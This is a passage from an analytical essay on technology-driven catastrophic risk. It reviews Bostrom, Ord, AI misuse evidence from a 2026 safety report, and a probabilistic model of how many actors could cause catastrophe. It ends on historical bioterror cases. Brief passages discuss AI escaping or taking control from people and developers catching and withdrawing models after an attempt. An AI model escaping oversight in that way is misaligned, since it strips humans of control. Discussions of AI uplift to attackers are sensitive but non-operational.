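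Bostrom's "Type-1 vulnerability" is the closest to the worries of the 2000s. In this scenario, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, with today's limited policing and global governance, the few people willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves make its devastation extremely likely. A technology can create this vulnerability by making moderate harm extremely easy to cause or extreme harm moderately easy to cause.

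The more people who can use a technology successfully, the less destructive each attack has to be to cause devastation, which means 1.2 billion deaths. If each attack killed a million people, it would take 1,200 attacks to reach that total, so the technology would have to be easy enough for well over a thousand people to use successfully. At 100 million deaths per attack, it would take twelve attacks. If one attack could kill 1.2 billion people, a single success would be enough, even if most attempts failed.

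The other types of vulnerability can arise without more people gaining the means to cause devastation. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors, such as states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. In Type-2b, many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating, as it would be if global warming were several times worse. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who believe its benefits outweigh its costs accidentally cause devastation by using it.

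Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He rejects giving up technology altogether, since a complete halt to invention would itself be a catastrophe. Joy had wanted to relinquish only the most dangerous technologies, and Bostrom agrees that forgoing particular lines of work can make sense. More broadly, he favors differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first if possible. But he doubts that this would be enough against a lasting danger, and argues that only far stronger policing and global governance would give general protection.

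### Is there a trend?

The economist Robin Hanson, who admires Bostrom's work, replied to an early version of the paper in a November 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He observes that many people in the technology industry believe it is getting easier for small groups to do great damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes or computers, but says he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of them.

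Hanson also cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who asserted in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Taken literally, this is doubtful, since a pilot can crash a full airliner, though an arsonist in a crowded theatre two centuries ago could also have killed hundreds. More usefully, Hanson cites Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who plotted an index of the theoretical deadliness of weapons through history. The index rises faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

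The lack of a trend toward more dangerous individuals is weak evidence against Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, because a black ball need not come at the end of a trend. In the "easy nukes" story, the damage that individuals could do would have stayed level until the week Szilard's secret got out, and then risen sharply. The missing trend is much better evidence against people who say that individuals are already growing steadily more dangerous. Hanson is clear that they are his main target, since Bostrom doesn't say that the world is in fact vulnerable. Cost per death is also an imperfect guide to what a small group can do, because somebody who steals a weapon doesn't pay for its development.

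Hanson also objects to designing government around extreme scenarios, just as lawyers warn against rewriting the law to suit an extreme case. For every unlikely disaster that stronger government might prevent, someone can imagine another that it might cause, and it is very hard to weigh one against the other. He also thinks that governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the policy response to nanotechnology as an example. Bostrom would accept much of this. He says that he is adding one consideration among many, and he acknowledges that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never give up power. But he disagrees with Hanson about waiting, because a black ball might leave only days or hours between the first clear sign of danger and the first attack, and nobody can build new institutions that quickly.

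### Can anyone look into the urn?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković rejects the comparison of invention to drawing balls at random from an urn. He argues that engineers develop, test and improve each technology in steps, building on technologies that already exist. It should therefore be possible to map which inventions lead to which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Just as a good mechanic knows what each part of a car does and which parts tend to fail, researchers with such a map could identify dangerous technologies in advance and leave them undeveloped.

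Bostrom had partly conceded the point. He admits that differential technological development makes no sense if the colour of every ball comes as a complete surprise. He suggests imagining that the balls have textures that hint at their colours, and that elastic bands tie some of them together, so that pulling out one drags others along. He also replaces the single hand in the urn with a crowd of prospectors grabbing for gold and glory. Ćirković mentions this page only in a footnote, as a mild deviation from the metaphor, but it brings their views quite close, since both think that people can sometimes see a dangerous technology coming.

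Mapping the catastrophic risks of technology is difficult partly because nobody has seen a technology destroy a civilization, so there are no past cases to study. Ćirković answers those who think the task too complex by recalling how often experts have been wrong about what was impossible. Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris, and in 1949 John von Neumann thought that computers had about reached their limits. But these examples also weaken Ćirković's argument, because Wright and von Neumann knew their fields better than almost anyone alive and still misjudged what would soon be possible.

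A good map would also be dangerous. Szilard couldn't explain what physicists should avoid without telling them how to do it, and a map of the most dangerous areas of biology would have the same problem on a larger scale. Mapping therefore seems most useful where it can be coarse, for example to warn a funding agency that a whole line of research deserves more caution.

Ćirković's second proposal, which he names after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, is to shrink the apocalyptic residual. The character, Ye Wenjie, is an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of the residual, so opposing them would shrink it. He adds that heavy surveillance might drive more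 people into it. A fictional character is not evidence of how many real people are like her, though Ćirković also refers to scholars who have noticed a morbid streak in totalitarian movements.

Bostrom had already guessed that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he treats it as roughly equally likely that the number is a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. If one person can kill everyone, it makes no difference whether a thousand people want to or five hundred. Halving the residual saves civilization only if the original number of people was just large enough to destroy it and half that number is too small. The range from a million people to the whole population is a little under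 four factors of ten, and halving covers about 0.3 of one factor, or roughly 8 per cent of the range. This estimate depends entirely on Bostrom's assumption about how destructive the technology might be. If attacks that kill a few million people are much more likely than attacks that kill billions, Ćirković's proposal would reduce the risk considerably more.

### Ord's odds

Bostrom's 2019 paper doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. By this he meant human extinction or an equally permanent loss. He went through his figures in episode #72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

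| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| AI whose aims conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million |

AI and engineered pandemics make up about four fifths of Ord's estimate of the total risk. His evidence is best for the natural risks, which add little to that total. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The true risk must be far lower, and Ord puts it at around one in 10,000 a century. The argument covers even undiscovered natural dangers, but it doesn't apply to new technologies because humanity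 has no comparable record of surviving them.

Ord thinks engineered pandemics are a greater risk than natural ones mainly because a person could aim to kill as many people as possible. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host helps a germ only if it aids that spread. He thinks little of the risk comes from research that makes existing germs more dangerous in order to study them, since even an escaped one would be unlikely to kill everyone. He worries more about military programmes, and also mentions cults that might want to kill everyone, though they have much less money than an army. These are good reasons to put the risk above that of a natural pandemic, but they don't explain why it should be about 300 times as high, as Ord's figures imply, rather than 30 or 3,000 times.

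Ord reaches his 10 per cent figure for AI by multiplying two guesses. He gives a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they do, they lose control of their future. He compares humanity's position to that of orangutans, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. The figure is about what AI might do on its own, so it isn't evidence that AI helps people to attack one another.

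*The Precipice Revisited* (2024) explained that Ord's figure for nuclear war was low partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause human extinction. His table estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, and a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people might not count as one, though it would be a global catastrophe by almost any definition. The table therefore doesn't show that engineered pandemics are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to kill tens of millions of people.

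Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that these numbers are his own subjective estimates and that his account of each risk doesn't compel anyone to accept them. He gave numbers because words like "serious" could mean almost anything. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes the book's caveat that they are meant to show the right order of magnitude, but raises the worry that readers will anchor on them anyway. The total also reflects Ord's expectation that people will start to take these dangers seriously. If they carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the risk at one in three.

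Others had put numbers on these risks before Ord. Rees had given civilization even odds of surviving the century, and in an informal 2008 poll, mostly of academic experts, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a short notice of his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote of "a substantial probability" of disaster, and in the paper itself he called any figure below 25 per cent misguided. Ord's total is no better founded than these, but he improved on them by giving each danger its own figure, with a definition and a time limit, so that a critic can say which figure is wrong and why.

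By 2024 he thought nuclear risk had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear arms control had withdrawn. The picture for pandemics was mixed. Vaccines had arrived much faster than expected, but governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

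Ord also argued that language models such as ChatGPT could make it easier for malicious people to learn how to cause a pandemic, a point missing from the analyses of the 2000s. He saw this as speeding up an existing trend rather than as a new kind of risk, because the skills needed for biotechnology were already spreading to people with less training and more basic laboratories. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to.

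### Sorting the risks from AI

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger listed malicious users among the dangers of AI. They complained that public debate alternated between unemployment and a superintelligence fixated on some random goal. They set out several dozen scenarios in a grid, counting only those that would cause human extinction or end civilization.

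The grid classifies scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the catastrophe. The AI can be narrow, which means it is good at particular tasks; "young", which means it is somewhat above human level and has begun to improve itself; or "mature", which means it has taken over the world. The cause might be a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company that takes risks for profit, the AI itself, or a group of actors in an arms race. A scenario's position in the grid suggests how long people have to prepare and whom they should try to stop.

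Turchin and Denkenberger argue that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help with narrow AI, because narrow systems depend on the people who use them. An obedient system would also obey a terrorist. They list the use of narrow AI by bioterrorists among the scenarios that others had neglected, and leave some items out of their discussion to avoid giving anyone ideas.

The classification is less useful for showing which dangers matter. Turchin and Denkenberger include scenarios as different as a virus that attacks household robots and a war between galactic civilizations, but leave the probability of each to future work. They also call AI "millions of times more powerful than nuclear weapons" without saying what such a comparison would measure. The systems that worry people most today don't fit their stages very well. A general-purpose language model isn't narrow,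 because it can discuss almost any subject, but it can be a very useful assistant long before it can improve itself or fight for its own survival.

### Misuse in the *International AI Safety Report*

By 2026 researchers could test such systems directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Governments commissioned the series after a summit in 2023, and it makes no policy recommendations. The report covers fraud and manipulation as well as the two kinds of misuse most relevant to global catastrophe: cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

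The evidence on cyberattacks includes real attacks. Criminals and groups linked to states use AI systems to analyse known weaknesses in software and write malicious code, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled buyers. In one competition, an AI system working alone found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of a break-in. But Bengio and colleagues found no report of an attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. Attackers had mostly used AI to do familiar things faster or more often, and it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

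The evidence on biology is further from real harm. In one study, a model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, which suggests that AI systems can pass on some of the practical knowledge that once came only with experience. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards as a precaution. They had not shown that the models would help novices to develop weapons, but their tests couldn't rule it out.

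Bengio and colleagues call the evidence from experiments on AI assistance mixed and explain why it is likely to stay incomplete. A realistic experiment might break the law or a weapons treaty, so researchers use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Governments classify some of the relevant data, and companies withhold some of their results. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly enables beginners or makes skilled people more efficient.

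All of this evidence dates from before December 2025, and some of it is likely to be out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that fully automated cyberattacks remained limited because AI systems had trouble completing long sequences of steps. They also wrote that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would more than triple in a year, so the limits of AI agents in 2025 are a poor guide to their limits now.

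### What changed and what stayed the same

For the 2000s, the table includes Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), Joy, and the biotechnology chapter by Nouri and Chyba. Bostrom singled out nanotechnology and machine intelligence as the technologies that would bring unprecedented risks.

| Work | Technologies feared | Who acts | What AI does | What counts as evidence | Probability | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
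| Joy (2000) | Genetics, nanotechnology, robotics | Extreme individuals | Provides computing power; robots may copy themselves | Trends in computing, conversations with experts | None of his own | Relinquish the most dangerous technologies |
| Bostrom (2002) | Nanotechnology above all, also nuclear war, AI and biology | States, groups or one person; AI's builders by mistake | Acts on its own if badly programmed | Reasoning about future technologies | At least 25 per cent, with no date | Develop protective technologies first |
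| Nouri and Chyba (2008) | Biotechnology | States, small groups, individuals; laboratories by accident | No role | Published experiments, speed of DNA synthesis | None | One strategy for natural disease, attacks and accidents |
| Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) | AI, alone or with other technologies | Careless, malicious or profit-seeking people; AI itself | Serves as a tool or weapon, or acts on its own | Scenarios, many from earlier literature | None | Different measures for each level of AI |
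| Bostrom (2019) | Any that is easy or tempting enough to use destructively | The apocalyptic residual, states, or very many ordinary people | One possible danger among several; also helps with surveillance | Thought experiments, nuclear history | None | Far stronger policing and global governance |
| Ord (2020, 2024) | AI and engineered pandemics above all | AI itself, states, cults | Takes control from people; later, also teaches attackers | Science where it exists, personal judgement elsewhere | 1 in 6 within a hundred years | Public attention, better defences against disease |
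| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | General-purpose AI | Criminals, state-linked groups, novices and experts; AI itself | Assists attackers; might escape control | Tests, experiments, reports of incidents | None overall | Reviews safeguards without recommending policies |

Later analyses have improved most in how they define catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord both say how bad an event must be to count, which Joy never did. But their thresholds differ, so their conclusions can't simply be combined. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition, but if civilization recovered, Ord wouldn't count it as an existential catastrophe.

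Claims have also become more conditional. Joy thought the new technologies were dangerous because knowledge alone would be enough to use them. Bostrom, in his vulnerable world hypothesis, says what will happen if technology advances and the world's institutions stay as they are. AI companies now write similar conditions into their safety policies, which require certain protections once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. A conditional claim is easier to defend, and people can see from it what they would have to change. But it can also be so heavily qualified that no evidence would count against it, which is nearly true of the vulnerable world hypothesis.

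In 2001, Brown and Duguid could only guess what software would be able to do. Researchers can now give a model a thousand questions and count its mistakes, which is better evidence. These tests measure an ability that might contribute to a catastrophe, but the steps from that ability to a catastrophe remain about as uncertain as before. None of the tests that Bengio and colleagues describe yields a probability that could replace Ord's estimate of one in 30.

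Later analyses pay less attention to nanotechnology because nobody built the machines that Joy and Bostrom feared. In 2019 Bostrom mentions them only in passing, among several technologies that might produce a black ball. In 2002 he had ranked nanotechnology above nuclear war, which was reasonable if one accepted that the technology was coming. This should make people a little humble about the current list.

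The core argument has hardly changed. Ord's worry about language models in 2024 is the same as Joy's worry about the spread of knowledge, except that language models can teach people more effectively than earlier sources could. Biology remains a concern because Joy feared things that copy themselves, and germs already do this, while molecular factories don't exist and robots still need people to build them.

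Later authors know little more than earlier ones about who would cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. He offers no data for this figure, and if the true rate were one in a billion, there would be eight such people.

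## How does the chance of catastrophe change as more people gain the means?

Eight people who want to destroy civilization are no danger if none of them has the means. The danger grows as they gain the means, and the basic calculation of how fast it grows is the same as for the chance of throwing at least one six with a die. The chance of not throwing a six is 5/6 for one throw and (5/6)⁴, or 48 per cent, for four throws, so the chance of at least one six in four throws is 52 per cent.

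*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applied this reasoning to civilizations in which technology has given thousands or millions of individuals the power to end them. It covers extraterrestrial civilizations as well as human ones, since we might not have heard from extraterrestrials because their civilizations quickly destroy themselves.

Suppose that n actors have the means, and that each has probability p of causing a catastrophe in any one year. Here p combines how often an actor tries with how often an attempt succeeds. One actor gets through a year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, all of them get through the year with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and they get through T years with probability (1 − p)ⁿᵀ. Therefore:

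chance of at least one catastrophe in T years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵀ

If each of 100 actors has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 10 per cent after 105 years, 50 per cent after 693 and 95 per cent after about 3,000.

The chance of catastrophe depends on n and T only through their product, which is measured in actor-years. At this p, the chance reaches 10 per cent after about 10,500 actor-years, which is about a century for 100 actors or a year for 10,000. Multiplying actor-years by p gives the accumulated risk, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calls the cumulative hazard. When p is small, the chance of catastrophe is very nearly 1 − e^(−accumulated risk). An accumulated risk of 0.1 means a 9.5 per cent chance, 1 means 63 per cent, and 3 means 95 per cent.

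The answer depends heavily on p. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a world of 10 billion people in which 500 have access to a "doomsday button". If each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance of collapse within a decade is 99 per cent. That p is about a hundred times the one in the previous example. At the earlier rate of one in 100,000 a year, the same 500 people would give a 5 per cent chance per decade.

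The formula also turns yearly estimates into long-term ones. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI systems gained several hypothetical abilities. If these rates held steady, the chance over ten years would be 3 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher one. Over fifty years it would be 14 and 53 per cent. (An epidemic of that size is still far short of the 10 million deaths that many writers require for a global catastrophe.)

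### The dangerous decade

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, objected that n, the number of people with the means to cause a catastrophe, grows as equipment gets cheaper. They assumed that n doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, and concluded that the chance of catastrophe would rise from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", which could start as early as the 2020s.

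They never finished the draft, and it still contains their questions to each other. When Turchin posted it online, he said work had stopped in 2018. He wrote that he now thought AI and warfare with billions of drones outweighed the other risks, but that the idea of explosive growth in the total risk still held.

The draft's main graph starts with one actor and a p of one in 100,000, and plots this formula, where t is the number of years:

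1 − 0.99999^(t × e^(0.5t))

The formula gives a 98.7 per cent chance of catastrophe after 20 years, but it contains two mistakes. First, it multiplies the number of actors in year t, e^(0.5t), by the whole period, as if everyone who has the means in year 20 had them from the beginning. Second, the growth rate is too high, because e^(0.5t) doubles every 1.4 years rather than every two. This gives about 22,000 actors after 20 years instead of 1,024.

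Shovelain and Turchin also give the correct formula, which multiplies together the chances of avoiding a catastrophe in each year. Beside it, one of them asks why they can't put the growing number of actors into the original equation. That equation uses the total number of actor-years, and multiplying the latest number of actors by the number of years would overstate this total, because most of the actors gained the means only in later years.

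If the number of actors grows at a steady rate, the number of actor-years is the final number of actors minus the initial number, divided by the growth rate. Doubling every two years is a growth rate of 0.347 a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 2). After 20 years there have been 1,023 ÷ 0.347, or about 2,950, actor-years, and the total chance is about 3 per cent. Correcting only the growth rate would have lowered the draft's figure to 19 per cent, and correcting only the addition would have lowered it to 36 per cent.

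This is the corrected calculation over 40 years, along with two variations:

| Year | Actors | Total chance if p stays at 1 in 100,000 | Total chance if p stays at 1 in a million | Total chance if p starts at 1 in 100,000 and halves every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 0.09% | 0.009% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 25 | about 5,800 | 15% | 1.7% | 0.025% |
| 30 | about 33,000 | 61% | 9% | 0.03% |
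| 35 | about 185,000 | 99.5% | 41% | 0.035% |
| 40 | about 1 million | almost 100% | 95% | 0.04% |

With p fixed at one in 100,000, the total chance of catastrophe passes 10 per cent near year 24 and 95 per cent near year 33, compared with years 13 and 19 in the draft's graph. The chance still rises steeply within about a decade, but the rise comes more than ten years later.

The length of the "dangerous decade" depends mostly on Shovelain and Turchin's assumption about how quickly the number of actors doubles. For the chance of catastrophe to rise from 10 per cent to 95 per cent, the accumulated risk must grow 28-fold, which takes a little under five doublings. That would take just under ten years if the number of actors doubled every two years, and about 24 years if it doubled every five.

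A table in the draft assigns calendar years to the curve "for illustration only", with year 10 as 2020 and year 20 as 2030, but nothing in the model supports those dates. The same table gives Sotos's constant population of 100 actors a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe after 100 doublings of technology, while the formula printed above the column gives 9.5 per cent. The 95 per cent figure looks like the result of a misplaced decimal point, and it contradicts the 3,000 years that Shovelain and Turchin correctly state elsewhere.

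Shovelain and Turchin also try a version in which the probability p itself rises as the technology becomes more dangerous. Catastrophe then goes from unlikely to nearly certain within about one doubling. But p rises from under 0.02 per cent to more than a third in less than three years, and soon afterwards it exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability. They left a query about this problem.

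### What a smaller probability achieves

If p is ten times smaller, it takes ten times as many actor-years to reach any given chance of catastrophe. When the number of actors doubles every two years, it grows tenfold in about 6.6 years, so the whole curve shifts later by that amount. Making p a thousand times smaller shifts the curve by only about 20 years. This is the most worrying result in the model, because if growth continues, a single improvement in safety, however large, only delays the rise in risk.

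Repeated improvement helps much more than a single improvement. If protection halves p every two years while the number of actors doubles, the yearly risk stays constant, as in the last column of the table. The total risk still rises, but very slowly.

It matters when the protection starts, because protection that only keeps pace with the growing number of actors holds the yearly risk at the level it has already reached. Suppose that p begins to halve only in year 20, when 1,024 actors have the means. The yearly risk then stays at about 1 per cent. The total chance of a catastrophe passes 10 per cent in year 27, but doesn't reach 95 per cent until around year 310.

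If protection improves faster than the number of people with the means grows, the total chance of catastrophe may never approach 100 per cent. A yearly risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every two years adds up to less than 3 per cent over all future time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an economic argument that people will put more effort into safety as they notice a growing risk of extinction, and that the risk will eventually fall unless they fail to coordinate. The arithmetic doesn't show whether real defences could improve that quickly.

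### Growth has to stop somewhere

The number of people with the means can't keep doubling every two years indefinitely, because starting from one person, it would pass the world's present population after 66 years. If the growth stopped at 1,024 people in year 20, the effect would be the same as if protection had begun that year. The yearly risk would stay at about 1 per cent, and the cumulative risk would take nearly three centuries longer to reach 95 per cent.

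Shovelain and Turchin considered that growth might be faster than they had assumed. They calculated that halving the price of a piece of equipment could triple the number of people able to buy it, because wealth is so unequally distributed. This is reasonable if money is what stops people, but the formula counts only actors who have got past every bottleneck, and a person who can afford a laboratory may still not know how to use it. Shovelain and Turchin's evidence of falling prices is also largely about DNA sequencing, which reads genomes and doesn't make them.

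Halting technological progress would not bring the risk to zero either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which is about humans losing control of AI, distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in the world from the danger of building a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes only the second kind, while the first accumulates month by month. The actor formula covers only the first kind. If progress stopped, people who already had the means would still have them, so Sotos's original case would apply, with n constant and the risk accumulating over time.

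### Unequal actors and shared causes

The formula gives every actor the same p. For a fixed group, this causes little error, because when the probabilities are small, the total risk is roughly their sum. One actor with a yearly p of one in 1,000 adds about as much risk as a hundred actors at one in 100,000 each.

When more people gain the means to cause a catastrophe, the risk may not rise in proportion, because the newcomers may be more or less likely to attack than the people who already had the means. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates what would happen if future AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of a biological attack, with no further safeguards. The number of people able to engineer a virus would rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes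 an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent, because Righetti expects people with less training to be less likely to try. If the yearly chance then stayed constant, the time needed to reach a 10 per cent chance of such an epidemic would fall from about 70 years to about ten.

The chance of catastrophe depends on whether p varies from person to person or is the same for everyone but unknown. Suppose that 50 of Sotos's 100 actors have a p of two in 100,000 and the other 50 could never succeed. The chance of catastrophe after 3,000 years is 95 per cent, as before. Now suppose it is equally likely that all 100 have a p of two in 100,000 or that none of them could ever succeed. The average p is the same, but the chance of catastrophe is just under 50 per cent, because in half the cases it never happens. Much of the uncertainty about a new technology is of this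 second sort, since a weapon that turns out to be impossible is impossible for everyone.

Actors are also not independent. Some belong to the same group, some imitate one another, and a single discovery can help all of them at once. If 100 people work in ten groups of ten, and the members of each group always act together, there are effectively only ten actors. A century without an attack is then more likely than if all 100 acted independently, but when something does happen, there may be ten attacks at the same time. Harm can also spread through cascades, in which one failure sets off others. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) found that safety analyses of nuclear plants significantly underestimated losses compared with the actual record, and argues that even the best analysis struggles with cascades. Potential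 attackers are probably harder to analyze than nuclear plants, which engineers design and can inspect.

### Smaller disasters as a brake

People also react to earlier attempts, which the formula leaves out. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how AI developers might justify releasing their systems, calls the formula "naive" for this reason. Developers may notice a failed attempt to cause a catastrophe and respond, for example by withdrawing all their systems. In that case, a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before developers notice a failed one.

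The chance of catastrophe can fall sharply if catching one attempt prevents all later ones. Suppose there will be 500 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 99 per cent. If each attempt also has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and the first one caught ends the rest, the chance of a success before then is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. A company that runs its AI models on its own computers can withdraw them after catching one attempt, but nobody can withdraw a laboratory technique that thousands of people have already learned. For most technologies, the true figure would therefore lie somewhere between 2 and 99 per cent.

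Shovelain and Turchin discuss how a smaller catastrophe might stop technological progress before anyone can cause human extinction. Smaller catastrophes are probably more common than larger ones, so one of them may come first. They took the idea from the physicist Willard Wells, who estimated that smaller catastrophes were two or three times as likely as larger ones. Popescu (2009), in *Apocalypse When?*, reports a talk at which Wells said that human survival depended on a cataclysm that wiped out civilization. It might be doomsday for 4 billion people, he said, but it would "probably rescue our species from extinction". A graduate student in the audience called the talk nonsense and said that nothing in it was remotely provable.

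*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts to estimate that, of the pandemics that kill at least 1 per cent of the world's population, between 12 and 16 per cent would kill at least 10 per cent. If the first pandemic to kill at least 1 per cent led the world to prevent all later ones, the chance of ever having one that killed a tenth of humanity would be at most 16 per cent, however many people had the means to cause one. But that first pandemic would itself be a global catastrophe, killing at least 80 million people, so this limit is reassuring only to people whose sole concern is extinction or something close to it.

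Governments must also act quickly to slow the growth in the number of actors. In the corrected model, the chance of a first catastrophe reaches 50% around year 29. If one happens then and the number of actors keeps growing, there is a 50% chance of a second within one doubling time, because the accumulated risk doubles whenever the number of actors does. Governments would have about two years to act if the number doubled every two years, or about a month if it doubled every month. Shovelain and Turchin similarly warn that, if the number of actors grew very quickly, many smaller catastrophes could happen at once and add up to a global one.

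A disaster might not slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors racing to build artificial general intelligence. In that model, a limited disaster doesn't change the race unless it also changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by making them liable for damage. If they hold certain beliefs about each other, they would go faster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how such a warning could lead to useful changes.

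### Why the model gives a shape and no date

If the number of capable actors keeps doubling, p doesn't fall enough to offset this, and nobody reacts to early disasters, the total chance of catastrophe stays low for a long time and then rises steeply. The exact numbers hardly affect this pattern. People living through the early period would see nothing alarming.

Differences in the estimated risk affect when a catastrophe becomes likely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts for the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. If the number of people with the means doubles every two years, a 200-fold uncertainty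 moves the dangerous decade by 15 years. Righetti's figures imply that each person able to engineer a virus has a yearly chance of about two in 100 million of causing a catastrophe, some 600 times smaller than the one in 100,000 in Shovelain and Turchin's example. He puts the yearly risk before any help from AI at between 0.02 and 1.4 per cent.

More sophisticated mathematics still depends on assumed probabilities. In *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, Alfano (2026) lets the yearly risk of nuclear war change over time and bases it on eight historical close calls. Seven happened between 1950 and 1991 and only one afterwards, which is a good reason not to treat the risk as constant. He multiplies the frequency of close calls, adjusted for those that remain secret, by the chance that one escalates into war. Under Cold War conditions, if the chance of escalation is 0.4 per cent and few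 incidents are hidden, the median survival time is 609 years. If the chance is 3 per cent and more incidents are hidden, it is 45 years. Alfano acknowledges that these results depend on the escalation probabilities he assumed, because eight incidents are too few to estimate the true ones.

A long record without a catastrophe would help in estimating the risk, as it does for natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, concluded from humanity's long survival that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. Ten years without a catastrophe from a new technology is much weaker evidence of low risk. Even if the yearly risk were 26 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe. And if the number of people with the means has been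 doubling every two years, the last two years account for about half of the total time, added up across everyone, that people have had the means.

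## What has kept individuals and small groups from causing mass death so far?

One reason is that hardly anyone has tried. Three cases come up in almost every discussion of biological terrorism. The people behind them had very different amounts of money, staff and training, so the cases give some idea of which of these matters.

### Three cases and what they cost

In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh poisoned diners at restaurants near their commune in Oregon. They made 751 people ill, and nobody died. The commune had several thousand members and was rich enough for its leader to own 93 Rolls-Royces. But the plotters wanted to win a county election by keeping other voters at home, so this was not a failed attempt at mass murder.

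The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause mass death. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war and came to think that his followers should help bring it about. By 1995 the sect had tens of thousands of followers, assets probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some recruits with science degrees. Its biological programme ran for years and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. Its chemical attacks, on the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed more than 20 people and injured thousands.

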